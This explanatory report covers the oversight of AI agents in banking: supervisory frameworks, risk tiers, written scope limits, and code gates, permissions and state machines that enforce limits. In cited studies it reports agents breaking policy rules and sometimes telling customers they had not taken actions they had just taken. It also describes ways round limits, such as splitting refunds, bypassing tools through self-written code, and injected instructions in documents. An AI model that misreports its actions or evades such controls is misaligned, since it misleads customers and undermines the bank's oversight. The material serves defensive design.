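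On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that deals with agents directly. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin titled after the government's new name for AI. The name doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

The framework sets no requirements for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

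Its first subject is the agent's purpose and permitted use. As Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may document the following before it deploys an agent and after any material change:

- what the agent is designed to do, and what it is not designed to do
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it could take
- when a person may need to review its work or suspend it

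The bank may then classify the risk of each use. The factors include the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers and on the bank's finances, and the agent's autonomy. They also include how sensitive the data is, how well the bank can explain the output, where the system came from, how wide its permissions are, and which other systems depend on it.

An agent's risk depends more on what it is allowed to do than on how sophisticated its technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank that reserved its strictest controls for its most advanced models could therefore leave its riskiest system with weaker controls.

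The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The questions in the table's last column are examples for the bakery's lending agent and don't come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question for the bakery's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Actions the agent may execute | Can the agent send a loan offer or only draft it? |
| Risk | Consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | What happens to the bakery if the agent misreads its accounts? |
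| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | What blocks an offer above the approved amount? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Who reads the monitoring reports? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Can staff process applications if they switch the agent off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did somebody last test the block on large offers? |

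The OCC also supplies an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers and defining each tier, so banks can set their own. Under the framework's main principle, which is also tentative, a bank's controls "could" become more intense as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks don't need to set a separate risk appetite for AI, but they are expected to manage its contribution to the credit, compliance and operational risks they already track.

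The framework may still influence banks. Under the OCC's regulations, examiners can't issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to fix, just because the bank didn't follow guidance, but they can refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct. An examiner couldn't fault the Ohio bakery's bank simply for lacking a document setting out its agent's permitted use. But if the agent made loans that nobody had authorised, the examiner could object to the unsafe lending and use the framework to show what better control looks like.

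Other US supervisors also favour sorting AI by risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

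### Singapore, Canada, the UK and the Financial Stability Board

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk guidelines for all the financial firms it regulates. The guidelines would cover AI, including agents, and firms would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They were still proposals when MAS released an accompanying handbook, according to ByteJournal's *From Model Cards to Runtime Governance*. MAS guidelines aren't law, but how well a firm observes them can affect how MAS views the firm's risk.

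MAS has also published a white paper, written with financial firms and technology companies, on controls that operate as an agent acts. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* presents it as a move away from static oversight of models. The white paper is an industry proposal, so firms don't have to adopt it.

Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers banks and insurers. It defines a model broadly enough to include AI methods, and a model's level of autonomy can affect its risk rating. The UK's main document is a 2023 statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It came out when banks had few if any agents, but its definition of a model allows for outputs that aren't numbers, so a bank could reasonably apply it to a system that produces text. It is aimed at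 banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The Financial Conduct Authority plans to apply its existing rules, as the previous section explained.

| Guidance | Force | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2, April 2026 | Not binding, and departing from it isn't grounds for criticism | Excludes them |
| US: OCC framework, November 2026 | A resource for examiners, with no requirements for banks | Covers them directly |
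| Singapore: proposed AI guidelines, November 2025 | Not law, but observance would affect the regulator's view of a firm | Includes them with other AI |
| Canada: E-23, from May 2027 | Not law, but the supervisor expects firms to follow it | Can include them as models |
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority statement, 2023 | Not law, but the supervisor expects the banks it covers to follow it | Doesn't mention them, but its definition may include them |
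| Financial Stability Board: June 2026 proposals | Not binding | Covers them directly |

The guidance that deals most directly with agents has the least force. The Canadian and British documents have more, but they contain little about agents. Singapore's guidelines could have force and also deal directly with agents once they are final. For now, a bank that runs the same lending agent in Toronto and New York may have to list, rate and validate it as a model in Canada, while the US guidance on models doesn't cover it.

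The bank could treat the agent as a model in both places. IBM recommends something similar in a white paper. It argues that agents need no new kind of governance, only more explicit and continuous model risk management. IBM sells AI governance software to banks, so it has a commercial interest in recommending continuous oversight.

### Five dimensions and four tiers

In April 2026, four days before the US regulators issued SR 26-2, a group of academics and practitioners published a more specific method. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, rate each use of an agent on five dimensions:

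- **Agency** is how freely the system plans and adapts over several steps.
- **Authority** is what it may do, from reading data, through updating internal records, to committing the firm to a transaction.
- **Impact** is the financial, regulatory or customer harm that a failure would cause.
- **Exposure** is how often the system runs, at what scale, and how far it depends on outside users, documents and data.
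- **Recoverability** is how easily the firm can detect, contain and reverse a failure.

Authority and impact matter most, and the other three factors can raise the risk further. The result places the use in one of four tiers.

| Tier | What the system does | Typical uses | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Drafts or recommends, with no power to act | Summaries, internal search, drafting | Read-only access, logs, human review before anything consequential |
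| 2. Bounded workflow | Takes several steps within set boundaries, with reversible actions | Document processing, internal automation | A list of approved tools, least privilege, approval before external effects |
| 3. High-impact | Influences or executes actions with material effects | Credit decision support, compliance work, messages to customers | Policy as code, a permission check at every step, records that allow a replay |
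| 4. Critical autonomous | Commits the firm to serious and possibly irreversible actions by itself | Autonomous transactions | No action without explicit permission, separate approval and execution, an immediate stop after any violation |

Heads of model risk at several large banks, including US Bank and Truist, reviewed earlier versions, so the scheme probably reflects how people in model risk departments think. Szpruch and colleagues illustrate it with worked examples but give no results from a bank that has used it. Nobody yet knows whether banks that classify agents this way have fewer failures.

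The scheme also differs from the OCC's framework on the riskiest uses, which the OCC suggests may warrant more direct human oversight. Szpruch and colleagues want firms to stop relying mainly on human review from Tier 3 upwards, because agents work too fast for reviewers, who usually see only a summary of what the agent did. They would have people set the limits and handle exceptions, while software enforces the limits at each step.

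The five dimensions leave out some of the OCC's factors, including data sensitivity. An agent with read-only access to money-laundering investigations has little authority, but a leak could warn a suspect and break the law. A bank using the five dimensions could count that danger under impact, but listing data sensitivity separately, as the OCC does, makes the danger harder to overlook.

### Classifying three uses

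Szpruch and colleagues don't classify the following three uses themselves, but their dimensions and examples point to a tier for each.

| | Drafting a file note | Cutting a credit limit | Sending a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Low: summarises given documents | Moderate: chooses which records to check | High: chooses the payee, amount and time |
| Authority | Reads files and proposes text | Changes the customer's terms | Moves money out of the bank |
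| Impact | Usually low | The customer may be unable to pay suppliers | Direct loss to the customer or bank |
| Exposure | Documents from customers | Thousands of accounts a month | Invoices and messages from strangers |
| Recoverability | An employee can correct the draft | The bank can restore the limit but not undo a missed payment | Poor once the recipient has moved the money |
| Tier | 1 | 3 | 4 |

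These tiers assume that an employee checks and saves the file note, while the other two agents act alone. Cutting credit limits would stay in Tier 3 even if a person approved each cut, because that tier includes credit decision support. But if the payment agent only fills in the payment form and an employee releases the money, Tier 3 seems right, because the agent no longer commits the bank by itself. An agent that can only move money between a customer's own accounts at the same bank might belong in Tier 2, since the bank can easily move the money back.

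Tier 4 controls must include a way to contain or reverse harmful actions. An instant payment often can't be reversed, so the bank has to be able to stop it beforehand, for example by holding any payment to a new payee for four hours.

The file note is the hardest of the three to assign to a tier. Section 1 described a loan officer who read only the agent's summary and declined a loan because the summary omitted an email about a broken oven. Szpruch and colleagues list drafting support under Tier 1 and credit decision support under Tier 3, and that summary is both. Its tier depends on whether the officer also reads the file, which no one can tell from the agent's permissions.

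### Can a bank trust its own tiers?

Cases like the file note give critics of risk tiers a good argument. The method has no scores or weights, so two careful people can put the same agent in different tiers. The department that wants the agent usually proposes its tier, and it may favor a lower one because each higher tier means more testing and a later launch.

Even honest classification can hide differences within a tier. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes under-classification, or sorting risks too coarsely, as an error that can build up unnoticed until it threatens the financial system. In the early 2000s, the market and regulators treated everything with an AAA credit rating as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of a complex mortgage product. A bank could make a similar mistake with forty Tier 1 assistants that each look harmless. If they all use the same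 language model, one bad update could introduce the same error into forty departments at once.

How the bank combines the ratings also matters. Suppose it scores each dimension from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) and takes the average. A simple program that pays invoices might score 1 for agency, 4 for authority, 4 for impact, 1 for exposure and 2 for recoverability:

(1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.4

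A system that can send the bank's money to strangers rounds to Tier 2 because its low scores for agency and exposure offset that danger in the average. The OCC's example describes this kind of system, and averaging would misclassify it every time.

A bank can base much of an agent's classification on facts from its access records, which show whether the agent can send money, change a customer's terms or write to a customer. The bank can use those facts to set minimum tiers, so that any agent able to send money outside the bank without approval starts in Tier 4, whatever its other scores. A department that wants a lower tier then has to persuade the second line of defence, which already checks tiers under Szpruch and colleagues' scheme. An increase in any of the first four dimensions, or a fall in recoverability, would prompt a new review.

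Minimum tiers work well for authority but poorly for impact. They wouldn't flag the agent that drafts the file note, because it only reads documents and proposes text. For such uses, the bank has to find out how people use the output, for instance by checking how often loan officers open the original documents. It should also keep the five ratings next to the tier, so reviewers can see why two Tier 3 agents differ.

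Abandoning tiers would probably be worse. If a bank gave its note-drafting agent the same controls as its payment agent, reviewers would spend more time on notes and have less for payments. Tiers are useful as long as the bank treats each tier as a minimum set of controls and also writes specific limits for each agent.

### A sample scope limit

Suppose the bakery also has a business credit card with a £10,000 limit, and an agent reviews such limits every month. The bank might write this scope limit for the agent, following the OCC's list of what to document. The amounts are examples.

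| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Review credit limits on business cards and reduce them where the bank's policy allows |
| Outside its purpose | Raising limits, closing accounts, changing interest rates, answering complaints |
| Who may start it | The monthly schedule or a named member of the card risk team, never another agent |
| Customers | UK businesses with limits from £1,000 to £25,000, except those with an open complaint or recorded financial difficulties |
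| Data | The customer's own card and current account records for the past 24 months, and its credit score. No money-laundering files |
| Actions it may take alone | Cut a limit by up to 10%, but never below the balance already owed |
| Actions that need approval | Any larger cut |
| Totals | At most 25% off one customer's limit in any 12 months without approval, and at most 200 cuts a day across all customers |
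| Cases for a person | Missing or contradictory records, or a customer who disputes the data |
| Suspension | The agent stops if staff reverse more than 2% of its cuts in a week |
| Tier and owner | Tier 3, owned by the head of business cards |
| Review | Every six months, and before any change to the language model, tools or limits |

The row on what lies outside the agent's purpose prevents the agent from gradually taking on new tasks without approval, which is a common problem. An agent that can lower credit limits already has most of the data it would need to raise them, so somebody will eventually suggest letting it do both. Raising limits creates a different risk, because the bank could lend people more than they can repay. Because the exclusion is in writing, a named person has to approve that task before it is added.

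A scope limit shouldn't use words such as "small", "routine" and "low-risk" unless the bank defines them. Software can't enforce "routine cuts only", and an agent asked to interpret the phrase could classify almost any cut as routine. "Up to 10%" leaves much less open to interpretation, though the bank still has to specify what amount the percentage applies to.

### How small actions add up

Without the row for totals, the agent could obey every other limit and still do what the bank meant to prevent. Suppose it cuts the bakery's card limit by 10% each month. After *n* cuts, the limit is:

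£10,000 × 0.9ⁿ

The limit falls to £9,000, then £8,100, then £7,290. By the third month it is 27.1% below where it started, although no single cut exceeded 10%. After a year it would be £2,824 if the bakery owed less than that. The bank has to measure the total reduction from the limit at the start of the 12 months, because comparing each new limit only with the previous month's would show a 10% cut every time.

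The agent needn't be malicious or faulty for this to happen. If the bakery owes a steady £5,000, it is using 50% of its limit at the start, 56% after the first cut, then 62%, then 69%. Lenders often treat heavy use of a credit limit as a sign of trouble, so each cut makes the bakery look riskier and gives the agent a reason for the next one, even though the bakery's finances haven't changed.

Other actions can add up across payments, agents, days or customers.

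| Actions | Limit that each one respects | Wider limit that they breach |
|---|---|---|
| Four payments of £4,500 to one supplier | £5,000 a payment | £15,000 a supplier each week (total £18,000) |
| Three agents each pay out £18,000 from one account | £20,000 an agent each day | £50,000 an account each day (total £54,000) |
| £19,000 paid at 23:50 and another £19,000 at 00:10 | £20,000 a calendar day | £20,000 in any 24 hours (total £38,000) |
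| 300 loans of £40,000 to cafés and bakeries | £50,000 a loan | £10 million to that industry (total £12 million) |

An agent allowed to open one customer's file at a time could still open 50,000 in a night, which amounts to copying the database.

A limit on each action controls the total only if the bank also limits the number of actions. If each payment can be up to *L*, then *n* payments can reach *n* × *L*. With a £5,000 limit on each payment and £15,000 a week for the supplier, the bank could allow three payments a week. That would keep the total within bounds, but it would also block a fourth payment of £50. A running total is more precise. The bank allows a new payment only if both of these hold:

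new payment ≤ £5,000

already paid + awaiting release + new payment ≤ £15,000

Counting payments "awaiting release" matters when several agents share a limit. Suppose £6,000 of the weekly limit remains and two agents each request £4,000 at the same moment. If the software counts only completed payments, both requests pass and the supplier receives £2,000 more than the limit allows. Reserving the money as soon as the first request passes prevents this.

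Each shared total also needs an owner. This shouldn't be the owner of a single agent, who may not know how much the other agents have used. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, including how models depend on one another, but that guidance doesn't cover agents. The OCC explicitly avoids implying that banks must add up their AI risk. Banks therefore have to assign these totals themselves. An account's manager could own the limit on that account, and the credit risk department could own the limit on an industry, so that no department can raise a shared limit just because its own agent has reached it.

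## How can limits on an agent's actions be enforced?

Writing down a scope limit doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it. A bank can put the limit in four places: the agent's prompt (its written instructions), a second model that judges what the agent produces, ordinary code around each tool, or the permissions of the underlying systems. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank whose agent may refund a personal customer up to €50 in fees per conversation. That limit would work differently in each place.

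| Place | How the €50 limit works | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions tell the agent not to exceed €50 | Nothing, though it makes breaches rarer | That the model follows the instruction every time |
| Second model | Another model approves or blocks each proposed refund | That a check takes place | That the check is right |
| Code around the tool | Software adds up the refunds and blocks any that would take the total above €50 | That this tool never exceeds the limit, if the recorded total is right | That the agent has no other way to pay, or that the customer deserved the refund |
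| System permissions | The payment system rejects any payment above €50 from the agent's account | That no single payment exceeds €50, even if the agent's own software fails | Anything the payment system can't see, such as which refunds belong to one conversation |

A limit is hard if software prevents the action whatever the model writes, and advisory if it depends on the model to comply. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in prompts "Pretty Please" requests and recommends a hard mechanism wherever the policy is definite enough for one. A model used as a judge falls between the two, because software can enforce its verdict but the verdict may be wrong.

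### Instructions and judging models

Prompts are easy to write and can express rules that nobody knows how to program, such as "be tactful with a bereaved customer", but they are unreliable for limits that must always hold. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that coding agents using Claude Opus 5 obeyed written policies 78% of the time when the policy was a direct instruction and 64% when it was conditional. Coding policies differ from banking ones, but many financial rules are conditional, such as "refund the fee if the customer reported the error within 60 days".

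Better models will probably break fewer rules, but a bank also has to consider how often the agent acts:

expected breaches = number of actions × breach rate

An agent that makes 200,000 refunds a month and breaks the limit on 0.1% of them would make 200 unauthorised refunds a month.

A second model can catch some rule violations. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested four open-weight models of moderate size on 156 customer service cases. The agents had a 40-section manual, mostly based on EU law, and the simulated tools carried out every request, including forbidden ones. With the manual in the prompt, the agents broke a rule in 9.6% of cases. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and message first, that fell to 6.4%. The reviewer didn't make the agents refuse more legitimate requests, but it increased the amount of text the models had to read by about 80%.

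The agents often miscounted the 14 days that EU law gives consumers to withdraw from a credit agreement. They handled 67% of these cases correctly both with and without the reviewer, probably because the reviewer miscounted in the same way. Huyut had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so stronger set-ups may count better, but ordinary code can already subtract dates without error.

The judge has to see the proposed tool call as well as the conversation, and it has to see the call before the tool runs. In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. For example, it might process a late withdrawal and then write that the deadline had passed and it could not help. A judge that read only the conversation would record a correct refusal.

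### A rule in code

Policy as code means writing rules in a form that software can apply before each action. The refund rule might look like this:

```
ALLOW refund
  ONLY IF identity is confirmed
  AND refunds already paid in this conversation + new refund <= €50
OTHERWISE block it and pass the case to an employee
```

Suppose a customer has confirmed her identity and asks for two refunds, a €30 card fee and a €25 transfer fee.

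1. The agent requests the €30 refund. The total would be 0 + 30 = €30, so the refund tool pays it.
2. The agent requests the €25 refund.
3. A gate, which is a piece of code between the model and the tool, looks up the earlier refund in the bank's records and calculates 30 + 25 = €55.
4. Because €55 is above €50, the gate never calls the refund tool. No money moves, however good the agent's argument for the refund.
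5. The gate sends the agent the reason and opens a case for an employee.
6. The agent tells the customer that an employee will decide on the second refund.

The gate has to get the amount already refunded, €30, from the bank's records. If it relied on the agent for that figure, the limit would depend on the model again. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies this principle in a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

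The rule's wording determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Block the transfer if the payee is on the sanctions list" lets the transfer through when the list is unavailable, because the software has found no match. "Allow the transfer only if screening found no match" blocks it. Rules for payments should take the second form. The same choice arises if the gate crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), Reddy, Challaram and Basu let the action proceed in that case, to avoid blocking legitimate requests. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a payment gate should block all transfers until somebody repairs it.

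A gate also needs to do something useful after it blocks an action. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared two responses across seven models. Blocking the step and warning the agent improved compliance for five models, although two strong models did slightly worse. Ending the run was the worst setting for four, because the agent could not correct its mistake. However, a warned agent can try again in a different way, such as splitting a €60 refund into two of €30, so the gate has to check the running total each time.

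Some rules depend on earlier events as well as the current request. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The rule denies any protected call that has no approval. The system also tracks where information came from, so a rule can block an email whose contents depend on a confidential file. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate, the recorded facts are true, and the rule matches what the firm intended.

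*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes an even stricter check for trading agents. Software would translate a firm's limits into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and allow a trade only after proving that the trade satisfies them. This could rule out errors in applying the limits, but a proof can't show that the firm chose the right limits or that the translation kept their meaning.

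### Permissions in the underlying systems

Under least privilege, each component gets only the access it needs for its task. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends giving each tool a restricted environment and a key that works only for particular functions. The agent handling the bakery's loan could have a key that opens only the bakery's file and expires when the case closes. The agent could not read another customer's file, even if it ignored its prompt and the gate had a bug.

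An allowlist names the permitted tools, payees or network addresses and excludes everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden items, which protects the bank only from dangers somebody has thought of. Amount and rate limits restrict how much the agent can do and how fast, and together they cap the loss before staff react:

maximum loss = limit per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

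If each refund is limited to €50 and the agent issues 20 a minute, it could wrongly pay out at most €50 × 20 × 30 = €30,000 in the 30 minutes before anyone notices.

Permissions are usually too coarse to replace the gate. A database can restrict an agent to one customer's file, but it doesn't normally record whether the credit committee has approved a particular memo. Many firms also run several programs through one shared account, so the database can't distinguish between them, and every program has the access that the most powerful one needs.

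The gate depends on permissions, because an agent that can write and run its own programs may be able to bypass the refund tool and send a payment request directly to the payment system. *ActPlane* (2026) tries to block such workarounds by enforcing rules in the operating system, below the agent's tools. A bank can also keep the payment system's key inside the refund tool, where the agent can't read it.

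### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers faced this problem long before language models. In 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, failed to update the trading software on one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new software activated code on that server that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code should have stopped once it had filled each order, but an earlier change had disconnected the count of traded shares it relied on to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

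The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found that Knight's account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, so the account built up positions worth billions of dollars. Stopping the orders depended on staff noticing the problem on a screen and working out its cause.

US law already required better controls. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is outside set bounds, or if it appears to be a duplicate. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

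The rule covers orders regardless of who or what wrote them, so it applies to an AI agent's orders too. These checks limit how much an agent can lose through a broker, but they don't test whether a trade is sensible, so an agent could still lose its client's savings through hundreds of small, correctly priced orders that each pass.

A trading error at Citigroup shows how hard and advisory limits differ within one system. In May 2022, a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader saw a pop-up with a long list of warnings and could dismiss it without reading them all. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

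### A credit memo as a state machine

Szpruch and colleagues apply hard limits to a whole process. In their example, a company asks its bank for a revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw on, repay and draw on again. An agent retrieves the company's accounts, computes financial ratios and drafts the credit memo, which sets out the case for or against lending. After a person approves the memo, the agent releases it.

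The process runs as a state machine, which lists the states a case can be in and the actions that move it between them. The software can't perform an action that isn't listed for the current state. The version below uses two flags, one for checked figures and one for a recorded approval.

| Action | State before → after | Condition | Figures checked | Approval recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Start → Retrieved | The source is on the allowlist and the accounts are recent enough | No | No |
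| Compute | Retrieved → Computed | A calculator's ratio matches the agent's | Yes | No |
| Draft | Computed → Drafted | The retrieved documents support every claim | Yes | No |
| Record human approval | Drafted → Approved | An authorised person has logged in and approved this version | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Approved → Released | Both flags are "yes" for this version | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the company earns £600,000 a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and has to pay £500,000 a year on its loans. The bank wants earnings of at least 1.25 times the payments. The correct ratio is:

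600,000 ÷ 500,000 = 1.20

The agent finds the earnings in two documents and adds them together by mistake:

1,200,000 ÷ 500,000 = 2.40

A second model might accept 2.40, which is a plausible ratio for a healthy company. The calculator takes the earnings directly from the accounts and gets 1.20. The results don't match, so the case stops and goes to a person. Once the ratio is corrected, the agent can continue with a memo stating that the company is below the bank's minimum. "Figures checked" means only that the ratio is correct, and the bank may still refuse the loan.

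The state machine also prevents release without approval. Its last entries are:

(Drafted, record approval) → Approved

(Approved, release) → Released

There is no entry for (Drafted, release). A case can reach Released only from Approved, and it can reach Approved only when the approval system records a decision by an authorised person. The agent has no login for that system. It may read "approved by phone" in an email or write "approved" in the memo, but neither creates the record.

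Szpruch and colleagues weaken the design by using a single flag, "Verified", for both the checked figures and the approval. The flag turns to "yes" when the calculator confirms the ratio, before anyone has approved the memo. Release requires the same flag, so only the lack of an entry for moving from Drafted to Released prevents early release. If a developer later added that shortcut for urgent cases and required "Verified = yes", the software would release memos that no one had approved. With separate flags, the shortcut would still fail because "approval recorded" would be "no".

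*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same confusion in trading, where a system reserves money for an order and later treats the reservation as permission to send the order. Their design ties each permission to one kind of action and one exact version of a document or order, and checks it again just before use. In the credit memo, any edit after approval should therefore reset "approval recorded" to "no", and a changed figure should reset both flags. Their software followed the written design in all 616 test cases and has handled live requests at an unnamed crypto platform, but they published no figures on how many errors it prevented.

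### Does the state machine remove whole classes of failure?

Szpruch and colleagues claim that their version "eliminates entire classes of failures". The claim is strongest for approvals, which the agent can't infer, invent or skip as long as the release tool is the only way to send out a draft. If the agent can also send email attachments, it could email the draft to the company without using the release tool. Documents may also contain malicious instructions meant to make an agent break its rules. The state machine limits what these instructions can make the agent do, but they can still distort the memo.

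A fixed rule can catch old data and wrong figures only if it is given the right inputs. In Szpruch and colleagues' example, the agent uses accounts that are 26 months old although the policy allows no more than 18. A software check would still pass these accounts if the company had uploaded the file last week and the check used the upload date instead of the date of the accounts.

The calculator has the same weakness. It revealed the double-counting only because it took the earnings directly from the accounts. If the agent extracts the earnings instead and passes on £1,200,000, the calculator correctly returns 2.40 and the software sets "figures checked" to "yes". The bank needs a second source for important figures, such as the accounts the company filed with a public register, and the check should compare the two sources before calculating anything.

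Other inputs are estimates. Szpruch and colleagues' design scores each state from 0 to 1 on alignment (how well the task matches verified knowledge) and confidence (how strong the supporting evidence is). The software compares the scores with fixed thresholds, so the same score always gives the same decision. But producing a score can require interpretation, as when judging whether an account supports the sentence "margins fell because of temporary energy costs". If that sentence wrongly scores 0.9 against a threshold of 0.8, it will pass every time. Szpruch and colleagues reject language models and measures of text similarity as the basis for binding decisions, but they don't explain what else could score such a sentence.

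They also say that the design prevents "orchestration drift", a gradual change in how the agent works. The state machine does prevent drift into forbidden steps. But it would not prevent other changes that fit their definition, such as relying more and more on one source of information, because each step is allowed.

### What happens when software enforces the rules

Szpruch and colleagues report no measurements, so the evidence has to come from other experiments. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) found that AI models recommended investments that broke set limits mainly because of calculation errors rather than poor judgement. This supports using calculators and exact checks, because code can catch such errors.

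The most detailed tests of gates come from simulated customer service for airlines and shops. Yu, Kim and Choi used a language model to turn written company policies into code and had a small open-weight model serve the customers. They measured how many of the agent's changes to bookings and orders broke the policies.

| Simulation | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
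| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 changes (6.9%) |

With the gate, the airline agent made far fewer changes but completed tasks more consistently, which suggests that it was not simply doing less work.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four rules by hand for the same airline simulation. With GPT-5.2, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a result they did not replicate. The best rule, which covered cancellations, was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time. Such rules added little in the shop simulation, where the tools already rejected many forbidden actions. A bank should therefore find out what its payment and account systems already refuse before it adds more checks.

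Turning a policy into code can introduce errors. Yu, Kim and Choi found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules that the language model had proposed. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could proceed. A much larger model also produced defective rules. Automatic checks repaired or removed these defects, but they couldn't detect a rule that worked as code but had the wrong meaning.

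To find faulty rules, the researchers ran the new rules on records of earlier conversations. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model had turned this into a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills. That rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended correctly. A bank can run the same test on its own past cases with little effort.

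Missing rules are harder to find because they block nothing and cause no error. In the shop simulation, a set of hand-written rules would have blocked 190 of the agent's original actions, but the automatically written rules caught only 153 of them. Employees therefore need to compare the code with the policy clause by clause.

Correct rules can also stop legitimate work. In a banking simulation, Yu, Kim and Choi used a gate that allowed payments only to people the customer had named or who already appeared in the account's history. The agent then couldn't pay a new bill whose account number appeared only on the bill itself. The share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 79% to 71%, although with only 16 tasks this could be chance. All three researchers work for the company that built the gate, and the company has not released the code.

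### Rules that are hard to write as code

Some duties can't be reduced to exact conditions. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks in regulated fields, including banking. In 55.5% of the 840 runs, the agent reached the right result but broke a required procedure, for example by filing a customer's dispute without giving a legally required notice. Of these 466 runs, only fixed rules caught 38, only a judging model caught 329, and both caught the other 99. Many of the requirements concerned the meaning of what the agent said, such as whether it had made a misleading promise.

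The judge's verdicts matched an expert's in 88% of the 120 runs used to develop it, but the expert found a failure in about 30% of the runs the judge had passed. Code, however, would have missed most of the problems in this experiment.

Checking investment suitability takes both coded rules and judgment. Code can block a recommendation when a required field is empty, but it can't determine whether the client understood the question about risk. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a system for briefing investors on Korean companies, in which code blocks recommendation-style phrases such as "buy", "sell" and target prices. Such a filter is easy to enforce, but it would miss "many people in your position choose this fund", which is closer to personal advice than "analysts rate the shares a buy", which it would block.

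Fairness is harder still for a gate to enforce because it is a property of many decisions together. If a lender approves 60% of one group's applications and 45% of another's, a rule may not be able to identify any single refusal as unfair. A gate that approved extra applicants from the second group to even out the rates would itself treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. When fairness tests find such a gap, the lender has to change its lending policy or the data behind it.

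Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest using fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and a language model for ambiguous ones, but they haven't tested the combination. It is safer if the language model can block an action or pass it to a person but can't override a fixed rule. If the model is wrong about the €25 refund, the customer may have to wait for an employee, but the agent still can't pay out more than €50.

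## When should an agent pass a decision to a person?

A refund above the €50 limit is easy to escalate because code can check the amount. Other cases should go to a person because the agent may be wrong, which the bank's records don't show directly. A bank therefore needs mandatory triggers that apply however confident the agent is, and separate triggers based on uncertainty.

### Mandatory triggers

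| Trigger | Example | How software can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | UK law leaves a decision to report suspected money laundering to the nominated officer | A list of decisions reserved for named roles |
| Request outside the agent's scope | The bakery asks how to restructure its ownership to pay less tax | The task isn't in the scope limit |
| Complaint | "Your mistake cost me a supplier" | A language model reads each message, and the customer can press a "complain" button |
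| Sign of vulnerability | The owner mentions a recent bereavement | A language model reads each message, and staff can flag the customer's record |
| Missing evidence | Last year's tax return isn't in the file | A list of required documents |
| Amount above a limit | The bakery asks for £60,000 and the limit is £50,000 | A comparison in ordinary code |

An agent should pass a complaint to a person even if it rates the complaint as certain to be unfounded. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, an expression of dissatisfaction can count as a complaint whether or not it is justified.

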